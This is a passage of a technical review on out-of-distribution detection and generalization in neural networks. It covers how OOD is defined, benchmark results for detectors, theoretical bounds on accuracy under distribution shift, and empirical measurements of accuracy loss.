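The survey also says that "distribution" has to be defined for each application. For most classifiers, it should mean the distribution of labels, so that only new classes are OOD. For a game-playing program designed for only one environment, it should mean the distribution of inputs, so that any change of environment is OOD. The survey treats some medical and privacy-sensitive systems the same way because their operators may want predictions only for inputs just like the training data. It therefore offers a second definition of OOD inputs as those to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". The words "does not want to" leave the decision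 to the developer, so two companies with identical networks and training data could classify different inputs as OOD.

### Which changes a detector should report

Ahmed and Courville (2020), in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, argue that OOD detection makes sense only for semantic changes. In their view, a deployed network should cope with a different camera or stronger image compression, but a new kind of object should trigger a warning. Their examples include an unknown species in a wildlife survey, an unknown disease in a diagnostic tool and an unfamiliar vehicle that moves in unexpected ways. A detector that reacts to every change would also warn about a different camera in each of these settings. Li and colleagues add that using a network's predictions to signal covariate shift conflicts with designing the network to work despite it.

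Ahmed and Courville acknowledge that what counts as semantic depends on the task. A bed in the middle of a kitchen is an anomaly for a scene classifier. A system that identifies objects should still recognise the bed, and wanting it to be less certain because of the kitchen would mean preferring a biased model.

Guille-Escuret and colleagues want detectors to cover every kind of shift, because any kind can make a system unsafe. They agree that handling a changed input correctly is better than rejecting it, but raising a warning may be easier than giving the right answer. Many detectors use only the outputs of a trained network, so adding one doesn't reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. Some inputs, such as computer-generated pictures submitted as photographs, should trigger a warning even if the network classifies them correctly. And if researchers test only on new classes, they end up with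 detectors designed for a kind of input they anticipated, although the detectors are meant to catch unexpected ones.

If the landing camera's monitor used the new-class definition, it would ignore fog, even though heavy fog causes the network to make more mistakes. With the broad definition, it would reject foggy pictures, including the majority that the network handles correctly. Wang and colleagues describe a self-driving car trained in daylight that needs both kinds of detector, one to report that a bicycle is an unknown object and one to report that night has fallen and performance may drop.

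### How a benchmark builds in a definition

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) includes a benchmark in which a network trains on 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures in ten classes. The team sets aside 1,000 of the 10,000 test pictures for adjusting the detector and labels the other 9,000 ID. It labels six other collections OOD, including one of handwritten digits, one of house numbers and one of scenes, after removing 1,203 pictures from one collection and 1,305 from another because they show CIFAR-10 classes. The team then computes the detector's AUROC. It decides which pictures are OOD without estimating how probable they are.

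Zhang and colleagues found no formal definition of OOD data in earlier work and proposed one. Roughly, a distribution is OOD if nearly all of its probability lies where the joint distribution of training inputs and labels has none. This is so strict that the normal distribution N(2,1) is not OOD relative to N(0,1), because both densities are positive everywhere. The definition also conflicts with the benchmark, which counts familiar classes as ID even when their appearance has changed. If fog never occurs in the training distribution, correctly labelled foggy pictures have zero probability under it and should be OOD by the definition.

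Researchers also divide OOD data into near and far. In the first version of the *OpenOOD* benchmark, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) use "near" for collections that differ from the training data only in their classes and "far" for those that also look clearly different. When the training data is handwritten digits, they count pictures of clothing as near because the background style is similar. In the later version, Zhang and colleagues group the OOD collections for CIFAR by content. ImageNet's thousand classes are too varied for that, so they group its OOD collections by detection difficulty. A low score on near-OOD data for ImageNet is therefore partly a result of the grouping.

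The same image can count as ID in one benchmark and OOD in another. In full-spectrum detection, as Zhang and colleagues call it, a blurry picture of a dog counts as ID because a classifier should still recognise the dog. But *Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) includes an experiment in which sketches of known classes count as OOD. A detector that rejects every sketch would do well in that experiment and badly on a full-spectrum benchmark.

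### Separating new classes from new appearances

If an OOD dataset differs from the training data in both content and style, we can't tell from a high AUROC which difference the detector used. Ahmed and Courville suspected that researchers were only getting better at recognising the quirks of particular datasets, and showed that trivial methods did reasonably well on the usual benchmarks. They recommended training on all but one class of a dataset and testing whether the detector can detect examples of the class left out.

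Hsu and colleagues tested new classes and changed appearance separately using DomainNet, a dataset of 345 object classes in several styles. They trained a network on photographs of about half the classes, then tested it on photographs of the other classes, sketches of the training classes, and sketches of the other classes. The table gives AUROCs for their own detector and for Hendrycks and Gimpel's simple score, which is the probability the network assigns to its top answer.

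| Test pictures | Top probability | Detector of Hsu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| New classes, photographs | 0.751 | 0.698 |
| Known classes, sketches | 0.755 | 0.845 |
| New classes, sketches | 0.818 | 0.891 |

The newer detector improved on sketches but got worse at finding new classes in photographs, the hardest of the three cases for both methods.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky built ImageNet-OOD to isolate new classes on a larger scale. The usual ImageNet training set has 1,000 classes, taken from a parent collection of about 21,000. Taking the OOD classes from the same collection keeps the pictures similar in source and style. The team removed the training classes and any broader or narrower versions of them. For example, they removed "frozen dessert" because it contains pictures of ice cream, a training class. They also removed every living thing, because the parent collection's hierarchy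 is inconsistent there and does not list cattle under herbivores. The team then spent 20 hours selecting classes by hand, excluding those that people confuse by eye, such as viola and violin. ImageNet-OOD has 31,807 images in 637 classes. Because it contains no living things, it cannot show how well a detector finds new species, one of the main uses that Ahmed and Courville had in mind.

The team tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks, a long-established type of image network. The table gives average AUROCs for four detectors. OpenImage-O is an older collection of pictures of new classes, taken from another source. In the last column, the ID pictures are sketches of known classes and the OOD pictures come from ImageNet-OOD.

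| Detector | ImageNet against OpenImage-O | ImageNet against ImageNet-OOD | Sketches against ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.464 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 | 0.318 |
| ASH-B | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.418 |
| KNN | 0.760 | 0.593 | 0.263 |

ViM and ASH-B, two newer detectors, clearly beat the simple score on OpenImage-O, but their advantage disappears on ImageNet-OOD, where the best of the nine detectors improves on the simple score by less than 0.01. Every value in the last column is below chance. ViM, for example, rates a sketch of a known object as more unusual than a photograph of an unknown one in about 68% of pairs.

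This could happen because sketches differ more from the training pictures. To check, the team used a separately trained network to measure how far each picture was from its nearest ImageNet picture. They then compared pictures of new classes with artistic renditions of known classes, such as cartoons and origami, at similar distances. ViM and two other newer detectors still detected the renditions more easily. For the top-probability score, the difference was not statistically significant.

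In one example, the team zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, and the classifier still recognised the bird with 98% confidence. ViM rated the original photograph as more familiar than 99% of ImageNet-OOD images, but the zoomed version as more familiar than only 61.6% of them.

The team also ran detectors on networks with random, untrained weights. Such a network has no training distribution, so a detector should perform at chance. But the detectors tended to rate blurred images as OOD and noisy ones as ID, while their performance on ImageNet-OOD stayed near chance. Part of the response to appearance therefore comes from the detector and the network's structure, not from training.

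In service, this sensitivity would make a monitor reject many correct outputs. With the threshold set to reject 75% of ImageNet-OOD images, the top-probability score also rejects 18% of the ordinary ImageNet pictures that the network classifies correctly, and 54% of the correctly classified pictures with artificial blur, noise and similar damage. ViM rejects 22% and 85% of the two groups, respectively.

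### Detectors on other kinds of shift

A detector that reacts to some changes of appearance may miss others. Guille-Escuret and colleagues tested detectors on BROAD, a benchmark of twelve datasets covering five kinds of shift from ImageNet. The AUROCs are for a Vision Transformer, a newer type of image network.

| Detector | New classes | Adversarial | Computer-generated | Corrupted | Several known classes |
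|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| ViM | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.26 |
| Combination of eight scores | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.73 |

The Mahalanobis detectors measure how far an input's internal features lie from those typical of each class. The last-layer version is the best in the table at finding new classes, but much weaker on computer-generated pictures and on pictures with several known classes. Averaging over all layers improves detection of attacks and corruption, but the detector then rates pictures with several known classes as more familiar than ordinary ones. The team combined eight scores by fitting a density model to the scores' joint values on correctly classified ordinary pictures. The combination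 has the best average, 0.84 against 0.78 for the best single detector, but on most kinds of shift at least one single detector beats it.

The high values for new classes seem to contradict ImageNet-OOD, partly because the test data differ. BROAD takes its new classes from three older collections, including OpenImage-O, and Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky criticise all three for overlapping with the training classes or for possible differences in style. The results also depend on the type of network. With ResNet-50, a convolutional network, the top-probability score reaches 0.87 on corrupted pictures but only 0.67 on new classes. However, the corruption was at its maximum strength, which made the changed appearance easier to detect.

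Training with examples of OOD data doesn't remove the problem. Wang and colleagues tested Outlier Exposure, which trains a network to give uncertain answers on unrelated pictures. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, it raised the average AUROC on six OOD collections from 0.944 to 0.986. In larger tests, including ones based on ImageNet, it lowered the overall average from 0.827 to 0.789 or 0.715, depending on the source of the unrelated pictures. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the earlier success to overlap between the OOD data used in training and in testing.

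### Systems that act

A classifier's answer doesn't affect which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards, so its own behaviour helps determine its later inputs. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, start from the distribution of a single step. The world is in state s, the agent receives observation o and takes action a, the world moves to state s′, and the agent receives reward r:

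p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o|s) · p(a|s, o) · p(s′|s, a) · p(r|s, a, s′)

A shift can originate in five places: the starting state, the sensors, the way the hardware carries out the agent's decisions, the behaviour of the world, or the reward. For a drone, these could be a new launch site, a dirty lens, less precise arithmetic on a cheaper chip, stronger wind, or a new penalty for noise. In this taxonomy, "OOD" means that such a change occurs between training and deployment, and "non-stationary" means that it occurs while the agent is operating. The label "OOD" doesn't identify what changed, so a system's success with a dirty lens is not evidence that it can handle stronger wind.

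This definition depends on the process that generates the data, so its result can differ from any judgment based on the inputs alone. An agent trained on recorded data may choose actions that lead to situations rare in the recordings. Its inputs are then unfamiliar, but Wibowo and colleagues don't count this as a shift, because only the agent's learned behaviour differs.

The process can also change while the distribution of initial observations stays the same. Suppose an agent starts on the left of a room with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left with probability only 0.3, but a mirrored camera makes the right side look like the left. The agent still observes "left" with probability 0.7. A monitor that checks only these observations cannot detect either change until the agent moves and the image shifts in the wrong direction.

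## Why a network's guarantees end with its training distribution

Engineers who propose a runtime monitor usually rely on the same argument, whichever definition of OOD they use. Shafaei and colleagues give a clear version of it, which comes down to four steps:

1. Engineers measured the network's accuracy on examples from one distribution.
2. The measurement supports conclusions only about inputs from that distribution.
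3. On other inputs the network may fail, and its output may give no warning.
4. The system should therefore detect inputs from elsewhere and reject them.

Step 1 describes ordinary practice. Step 2 is a statistical claim that holds up well. Whether step 3 holds depends on the network and the input, and step 4 needs assumptions that aren't in the other steps.

### What a test on 10,000 images establishes

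Suppose a network gets 200 of 10,000 independent test images wrong, an error rate of 2%. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the measured rate p̂ misses the true rate p by ε or more:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

With n = 10,000, the right side equals 5% when ε is 0.0136. We can therefore be 95% confident that the true error rate is between 0.6% and 3.4%, a margin of about 1.4 percentage points on either side of 2%. The margin is this wide because the inequality holds for every possible error rate. A calculation specific to rates near 2% gives a margin of about 0.3 points. Neither calculation depends on how the network works, but both require that the engineers did not adjust the network to the test images.

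Now suppose that 5% of the images in service come from a different source, and that the network's error rate on them is e. The overall error rate is then

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × e

The overall error rate is 1.9% if the network gets all the new images right and 6.9% if it gets them all wrong. The test contains no images of the new kind, so it alone can't determine where the rate falls between these values. With the sampling margin, the range is 0.6% to 8.2%. A million test images would reduce the Hoeffding margin to 0.14 points, but the best and worst cases would still be five points apart.

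A monitor that rejected exactly the new images would restore the guarantee, since the remaining images would all come from the tested distribution. If e were zero, the monitor would still restore the guarantee, but it would prevent no errors and would discard one correct output in twenty.

Real monitors are less exact. One with an FPR@95 of 40% accepts 95% of the ordinary images and 40% of the new ones, which lowers the worst-case error rate among accepted images from 6.9% to about 4.2%. But engineers measured that 40% on a particular collection of OOD images. If the new images in service are of another kind and the monitor accepts them all, the worst-case error rate is 7.2%, slightly higher than with no monitor, because the monitor has rejected only ordinary images. Shafaei and colleagues point out that a learned model used to judge another model's reliability also depends on the same-distribution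 assumption.

### Losing a guarantee without losing accuracy

When a test result stops applying, engineers no longer know the error rate, which may rise, stay the same or fall. Testing a network on handwritten digits, for example, does not guarantee its accuracy on printed ones. In an experiment in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026), a network trained on handwritten digits recognised the printed digits 0 to 5 and 8 fairly well but did poorly on 6, 7 and 9.

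Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, asks whether a new combination of familiar features should count as OOD even if the model performs well on it. For example, the training images might show one airport by day and night but another only by day, so a night image of the second airport would be a new combination. Valentin suggests withholding some combinations from training and testing the network on them, which would measure its performance where no guarantee applies.

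Training data alone can't determine what happens outside the range it covers. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with sin(x) between −π and π. A five-term polynomial matches the function there to within about 1%, but at 3π the sine is zero and the polynomial is close to 800.

They also prove how hard it is to tell two such candidates apart from noisy data. If the candidates differ by ε on average over the training range, the noise has standard deviation σ and there are n measurements, then no test can identify both candidates correctly with a probability above

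Φ(√n · ε / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. For 100 measurements, a difference of 0.01 and noise of 0.1, the limit is 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. More measurements help as long as the candidates differ somewhere in the training range. If they agree exactly there, the limit stays at 50% however many measurements there are.

Aguilar and colleagues then trained a network to approximate sin(x). Its error was 0.3% within the training range and 156% between π and 3π, where always answering zero would have given an error of 100%. An identical network that received sin(x) and cos(x) as inputs instead of x had an error of 0.3% in both ranges. The comparison favors the second network, because one of its inputs is the answer. Still, nobody could have predicted from their equal errors within the training range that only one of them would work outside it.

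TimesFM, a forecasting model pretrained on other data, continued the sine with an error of only 9%. But it also continued data from the polynomial as a sine, so its success on the sine depended on a built-in bias that happened to be right.

### The domain-adaptation bound

Information about how the two distributions are related can replace part of the lost guarantee. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound for a classifier h that chooses between two classes. With S for the training distribution and T for the distribution in service, it is

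ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ · d(S, T) + λ

The left side is the error rate in service. The terms on the right are:

- **Training-distribution error, ε_S(h).** An ordinary test estimates this.
- **Divergence, d(S, T).** Take any two classifiers that the learner could have chosen and compare how often they disagree on each distribution. Half the divergence is the largest difference between these two rates. Engineers can estimate it from unlabelled inputs, at the cost of a further term that shrinks as the number of inputs grows.
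- **Joint error, λ.** This is the lowest sum of the two error rates, on S and on T, that any single classifier available to the learner achieves. Calculating it requires correct labels from service.

The proof compares h with h*, the classifier that achieves λ. In service, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate in service is at most their rate on the training distribution plus half the divergence. On the training distribution, they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these rates gives the bound.

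If the training-distribution error is 2%, half the divergence is 30 points and λ is 3%, the error in service is at most 35%. It could be as low as 1%, because a classifier's error rates on the two distributions must add up to at least λ. Even a very high upper bound on the error is therefore not evidence that performance must fall.

The bound can be far higher than the actual error rate. Suppose the training inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, the correct answer is "yes" below 0.5 and "no" above, and the learner has to choose a cut-off. In service, all inputs lie between 2 and 3. Cut-offs at 2 and 3 give the same answer on every training input and opposite answers on every input in service, so half the divergence is 100 percentage points and the bound permits an error rate of 100%. Yet a learner that has found the cut-off at 0.5 correctly answers "no" to every input in service, so its actual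 error rate there is 0%.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example where the opposite happens. The example can be built from 2,000 points on a line. The even-numbered points are the training inputs, all labelled "no", and the odd-numbered points are the inputs in service, all labelled "yes". Any stretch of the line contains nearly equal shares of both groups, so half the divergence is only 0.1 percentage points. The shift is also a pure covariate shift, because each point always has the same label. But a classifier that answers "yes" below a cut-off and "no" above it can fit the training data only by answering "no" almost everywhere, so its error rate in service is at least 99.9%. Here λ accounts for nearly the whole bound, and comparing unlabelled inputs cannot measure it. The paper proves that, without labelled examples from service,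 neither covariate shift with a small divergence nor covariate shift with a small λ is enough to guarantee success for any learning method.

Many bounds for networks that predict numbers also add a penalty for the distance between the distributions. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the danger zone*, object that this penalty doesn't shrink as the training set grows, although errors on distant inputs sometimes do. They observed such errors shrinking in tests with a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing and with the equations of fluid flow.

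The paper proves a better guarantee for certain very smooth functions, called holomorphic. Suppose each input ranged from −1 to 1 in training and ranges from −ω to ω in service, where ω is greater than 1. If the function is smooth enough for that ω and the data contain no noise, the error of a suitably designed network approaches zero throughout the larger range as the training set grows, however the inputs are distributed in service. The smoothness required rises steeply with ω. In one version of the theorem, extending each range by 50% requires a function about six times smoother, on the paper's measure, than extending it by 10%. Solutions to many differential equations are holomorphic, but the theorem doesn't cover a detector that draws boxes on photographs.

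### Confidence far from the data

According to step 3, a network may also fail without warning. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that one common type of network becomes extremely confident on inputs far from its training data, so a classifier may not give the obvious warning of low confidence.

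A ReLU network uses units that replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive numbers unchanged. It divides the input space into a finite number of regions and applies one linear formula in each. If we keep scaling up an input, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) explains that the outermost regions extend indefinitely because there are no training data farther out to create new boundaries.

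From that point on, the score of each class changes at a constant rate. Suppose two classes have scores of 3α and 2α. The network converts scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives the higher-scoring class a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−α)). This is 73% at α = 1, 99.3% at α = 5 and more than 99.99% at α = 10.

The theorem holds for almost every direction, provided that no region's formula gives two classes identical rates of change, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. It also has a stronger requirement, that inputs can grow without limit. Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not apply directly to images.

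They therefore also ran experiments, in which they multiplied images of random noise until a network was 99.9% confident. The factor needed was typically 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. After they forced the pixels back into the permitted range, both networks were still more than 95% confident on over 98% of the images. The effect was milder with ordinary pictures. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence was 95% on its own test pictures, 80% on house numbers and 74% on classrooms. Even 74% is far above the 10% that would indicate complete uncertainty among ten classes.

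The theorem is about confidence and doesn't establish whether the answer is correct. In the cut-off example, a confident "no" would be correct for inputs between 2 and 3.

Other designs avoid high confidence on inputs far from the training data. Hein and colleagues proved that radial basis function networks, whose units respond to how close an input is to the training examples, give every class nearly the same probability on such inputs. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to a ReLU network and proves that this class dominates the original ones far from the training data.

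Networks that predict a number have a similar problem. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that, for infinitely wide networks of a standard type, some training sets make predictions grow without limit. Adding a single layer normalisation, a step that rescales the values inside the network, keeps the average prediction bounded for any training set. In small experiments, networks without this step continued the trend at the edge of the training range, while networks with it soon levelled off. A bound could protect a robot arm from an extreme voltage when a camera image is brighter than any in training, but a bounded prediction can still be wrong. If the true relationship is a straight line, the network that continues the trend is more accurate.

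### Drift towards a constant

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), Kang, Setlur and colleagues found a pattern that seems to contradict the theorem on confidence. They tested networks on shifted versions of eight image and text datasets. As the shifted inputs became easier to distinguish from the training data, the predictions tended to move towards one constant answer, roughly the one that would minimise the training penalty if the network had to ignore its input. For a classifier with ten equally common classes, that answer is a probability of 10% for each class.

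They trace the drift to how a signal passes through the layers. Each layer of a trained network responds strongly to a few patterns that are common in the training data. An unfamiliar input matches these patterns less well, so its signal weakens from layer to layer. Eventually the output depends mostly on the biases, the fixed numbers that the network adds at each layer, which alone produce something close to the constant answer.

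The two results are compatible because they concern different changes to the input. Hein and colleagues let the input grow without limit. Kang and colleagues used changes such as rotation, noise and artistic style, and their mathematical analysis covers only inputs of limited size. In the simplified network they analysed, doubling an input doubles the signal. If rotating a picture reduces its signal to a fifth, multiplying the rotated picture by ten makes the signal twice as strong as the original. The same network can therefore become less certain when a picture rotates and more certain when its pixel values grow. Kang and colleagues say they can't yet predict when the drift will occur, and they found exceptions, including adversarial inputs.

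Whether a monitor can detect the drift depends on what the network predicts. A classifier's confidence falls, but a network trained to minimise squared error drifts towards the average training answer. In the LARD 2.0 images, the lateral path angle is spread evenly between −3° and 3°, so a network that predicted this angle directly would drift towards zero, the value for an aircraft exactly on the centreline. That prediction would look reassuring wherever the aircraft was. When Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict their own uncertainty as well, the predicted uncertainty rose on unfamiliar inputs.

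They also used the drift to make a network abstain. The network predicted a reward for each possible action: 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten classes, the constant answer is −3.5 for naming any class and 0 for abstaining, so a network that drifts towards it will abstain. In tests, the network abstained more often as the inputs became less familiar, while a standard classifier almost never did.

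### Rejection with a proven error limit

Computer scientists have also studied whether a program can carry out step 4 with a proven limit on errors. In the framework of *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023), a learner receives labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled inputs from service. It must either reject the batch or supply a classifier whose error rate in service is below a chosen limit. To stop the learner from rejecting every batch, the framework requires it to accept with high probability when the training and service distributions are the same. The paper proves that if no single classifier does well on both distributions, any method's guaranteed error rate must include a term that grows with λ.

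One of their methods applies to classes separated by a flat boundary. The learner uses the training data to confine the boundary to a narrow band, then counts how many service inputs fall inside it. If few do, it accepts the inputs, because every boundary that fits the training data classifies the rest the same way. In the cut-off example, training data might place the cut-off between 0.49 and 0.51. The learner could then safely accept service inputs that all lie between 2 and 3, though none resembles a training input. The guarantee depends on whether the training data determine the answer, which they can do even for an unfamiliar input.

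A runtime monitor has to judge inputs one at a time. In the corresponding task, PQ learning, a learner may reject only a small share of inputs from the training distribution, and may accept and then mispredict only a small share of inputs in service. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that any efficient method for judging whole batches can be converted into an efficient one for single inputs, if the batch method works for every training distribution.

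For flat boundaries, however, an efficient method of this kind would solve a long-standing open problem in learning theory. Most known efficient methods assume that the training data follow a simple distribution, such as a multidimensional bell curve. Early versions could also reject a batch because of a tiny shift. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) introduced the first methods that must accept a batch when the training and test distributions are close.

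All these methods need a sample of unlabelled inputs collected in service to determine which inputs to reject. Engineers who fit a monitor to training images before the first flight have no such sample, so the guarantees do not cover their monitor.

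## How much accuracy falls on unfamiliar data

Researchers can't determine from theory alone how much accuracy a network loses in service, so they label some unfamiliar data and count the errors. The measured losses vary widely, although some papers treat poor performance as certain. According to *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, a model trained in the usual way will perform poorly whenever the test distribution differs from the training distribution.

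### Brightening a picture in steps

Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test pictures in steps and gave them to a ResNet-34, a convolutional network trained on the ordinary pictures.

| Brightness factor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 (original pictures) | 93.7% |
| 2 | 80.4% |
| 3 | 55.2% |
| 4 | 37.9% |

No step in this series clearly separates ID pictures from OOD ones. At factor 2, a monitor that rejected every picture would discard about four correct answers for each error it stopped. At factor 4, errors outnumber correct answers, but accuracy is still almost four times that of random guessing among ten classes.

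Guérin and colleagues discuss a definition that counts a set of pictures as OOD when the network's accuracy on it falls below a chosen limit. With a limit of 90%, the pictures become OOD at factor 2, and with a limit of 75%, at factor 3. This definition applies only to sets, and the same set can be OOD for one network and not for another. Under this definition, networks always do worse on OOD data, so researchers who want to test that claim have to choose the OOD data on other grounds.

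### Corruptions, re-collected test sets and field data

The older benchmarks keep the known classes and change something else, so every picture still has a correct label. They make the change in three main ways:

- **Corruption.** ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019, applies 19 kinds of synthetic damage, such as noise and blur, to ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures at five strengths.
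- **Re-collection.** For ImageNet-V2, Recht and colleagues gathered new pictures in 2019 by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could.
- **Field data.** WILDS contains ten datasets from practical applications. In three of them, the test data come from a hospital, wildlife cameras or years that are missing from the training data.

Two versions of CLIP show how much the results vary. CLIP learns from captioned images and classifies a picture by finding the class description that fits it best. OpenAI trained one version on its own set of 400 million images, and other researchers trained the second on LAION-400M, a public collection of similar size taken from the web. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) lists the accuracies of both versions for the same network design.

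| Test pictures | OpenAI's data | LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 63.4% | 62.9% |
| ImageNet-V2 (re-collected) | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| ImageNet-Sketch (sketches) | 42.3% | 49.4% |
| ImageNet-R (art, cartoons, toys) | 69.2% | 73.5% |
| ObjectNet (unusual views) | 44.1% | 43.9% |
| ImageNet-A (difficult photographs) | 31.4% | 21.6% |

The last three rows are not directly comparable with the first, because those test sets cover only some of ImageNet's thousand classes. ImageNet-A also contains only photographs that an older network had misclassified, which partly explains the low accuracy on it. The columns are comparable, though. The two versions are almost equally accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures, but the LAION version is 7 points better on sketches and 10 points worse on the difficult photographs. How much accuracy falls therefore depends on the model's training data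 as well as on the test pictures.

Both versions lose between 7 and 8 points on the re-collected pictures, although neither was trained on ImageNet's labelled pictures. Familiarity with the original test set is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) separates two causes of the drop using CIFAR-10 and a re-collected version of it. Networks trained on ImageNet alone lose less accuracy between the two sets than networks trained on CIFAR-10, but they still lose some. Part of the drop therefore comes from training on data like the original set, and part from the new pictures being harder for current networks, though people do about equally well on both sets. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) also identifies difficulty as a major source of the drop. It scores each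 picture by how easily a model confuses its class with others, and the OOD test sets had higher average scores than the ID test set.

Researchers have tried to prevent these losses with special training methods, with little success. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) describes a comparison of 14 methods on seven image datasets, in which most of the reported gains turned out to come from inconsistent testing. It also reports that even methods that excel on synthetic changes still lose a lot of accuracy on WILDS. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) conclude that no existing method has shown a significant improvement over ordinary training.

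### Accuracy on the line

Networks often lose accuracy on new data, but the loss can follow a regular pattern. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern networks, and plotted each one's accuracy on new data against its accuracy on ordinary test data. For many datasets, the points lay close to a straight line after the team rescaled both axes with the probit function, which converts an accuracy into a position on the bell curve (50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2).

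R², the share of the variation in accuracy on new data that the line accounts for, was 0.996 for ImageNet-V2, 0.990 for CIFAR-10 pictures with artificial fog and 0.984 for satellite images taken several years after the training images. For photographs from new wildlife cameras, it was 0.881 among networks pretrained on ImageNet but only 0.536 among those trained from scratch.

Miller and colleagues prove that such a line appears in a simple case. Two classes form bell-shaped clouds in a space of many dimensions, and a flat boundary separates them. The shift multiplies the distance between the centres by α and the spread of each cloud by γ, and also moves the centres in a random direction. With enough dimensions, the accuracies then fall almost exactly on a line with slope α/γ on the stretched axes. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, classifiers with 90%, 95% and 99% accuracy before the shift have about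 82%, 88% and 95% after it, so they keep their order. The proof requires the direction of the shift to be independent of the classifier, so it doesn't cover an attacker who chooses the direction after studying the classifier.

With the line, an engineer can predict a large loss of accuracy fairly precisely, which the domain-adaptation bound does not allow. But drawing the line requires testing several models on labelled data from the new source, and some changes in the data produce no clear line. When Miller and colleagues trained networks to find tumours in tissue images, those with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% at a new hospital. The scores still varied widely after the team averaged ten training runs for each type of model. For CIFAR-10 pictures with random noise in every pixel, R² was 0.44. It rose to 0.93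 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the pictures, as the theory suggests.

Spurious correlations are shortcuts that work in the training data but not everywhere, such as recognising cows by the grass they stand on. If a more accurate network relied more on shortcuts, its advantage should shrink or reverse when they stop working. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) derives the conditions under which a shift reveals a network's reliance on shortcuts, and shows that the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks it examines still show the line, which suggests that they don't test for this reliance, so the line may not mean that shortcuts do little harm.

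A line fitted to a whole dataset can also hide the opposite trend in part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used OOD test sets for groups of examples on which models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse. Some of these groups make up more than half of the test set. Some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst for up to 75% of patients at another, according to *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an article from MIT EECS, the department where several of the researchers work. For example, models that diagnosed patients better overall did worse on those with an enlarged central chest cavity. A search for examples that break a pattern will nearly always find a few, so the strength of the evidence depends on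 how large the groups are and whether their members have something in common. The team reports that the members do have something in common, and that it set aside the most frequently misclassified examples to avoid mistaking general difficulty for reliance on a shortcut.

### What web-scale training changes

In *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Salaudeen criticises the assumption that training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment. However, such training does make many older test sets less informative, because pictures that were unfamiliar to a network trained on ImageNet may be ordinary for one trained on the web.

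In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M for the kinds of damage used in ImageNet-C and easily found noisy, blurred and compressed pictures. A high score on ImageNet-C could therefore mean either that a model copes well with unfamiliar damage or that it saw similar damage in training. To tell these apart, the team invented six distortions that should be very rare on the web. They applied each at five strengths to pictures in 16 broad classes, giving about 131,000 images. The table shows the average accuracy of a large vision transformer pretrained on web images, before and after further training on the same distortions.

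| Distortion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patches of other images stuck on top | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Mosaic of small pictures in matching colours | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Bent vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Overlapping geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
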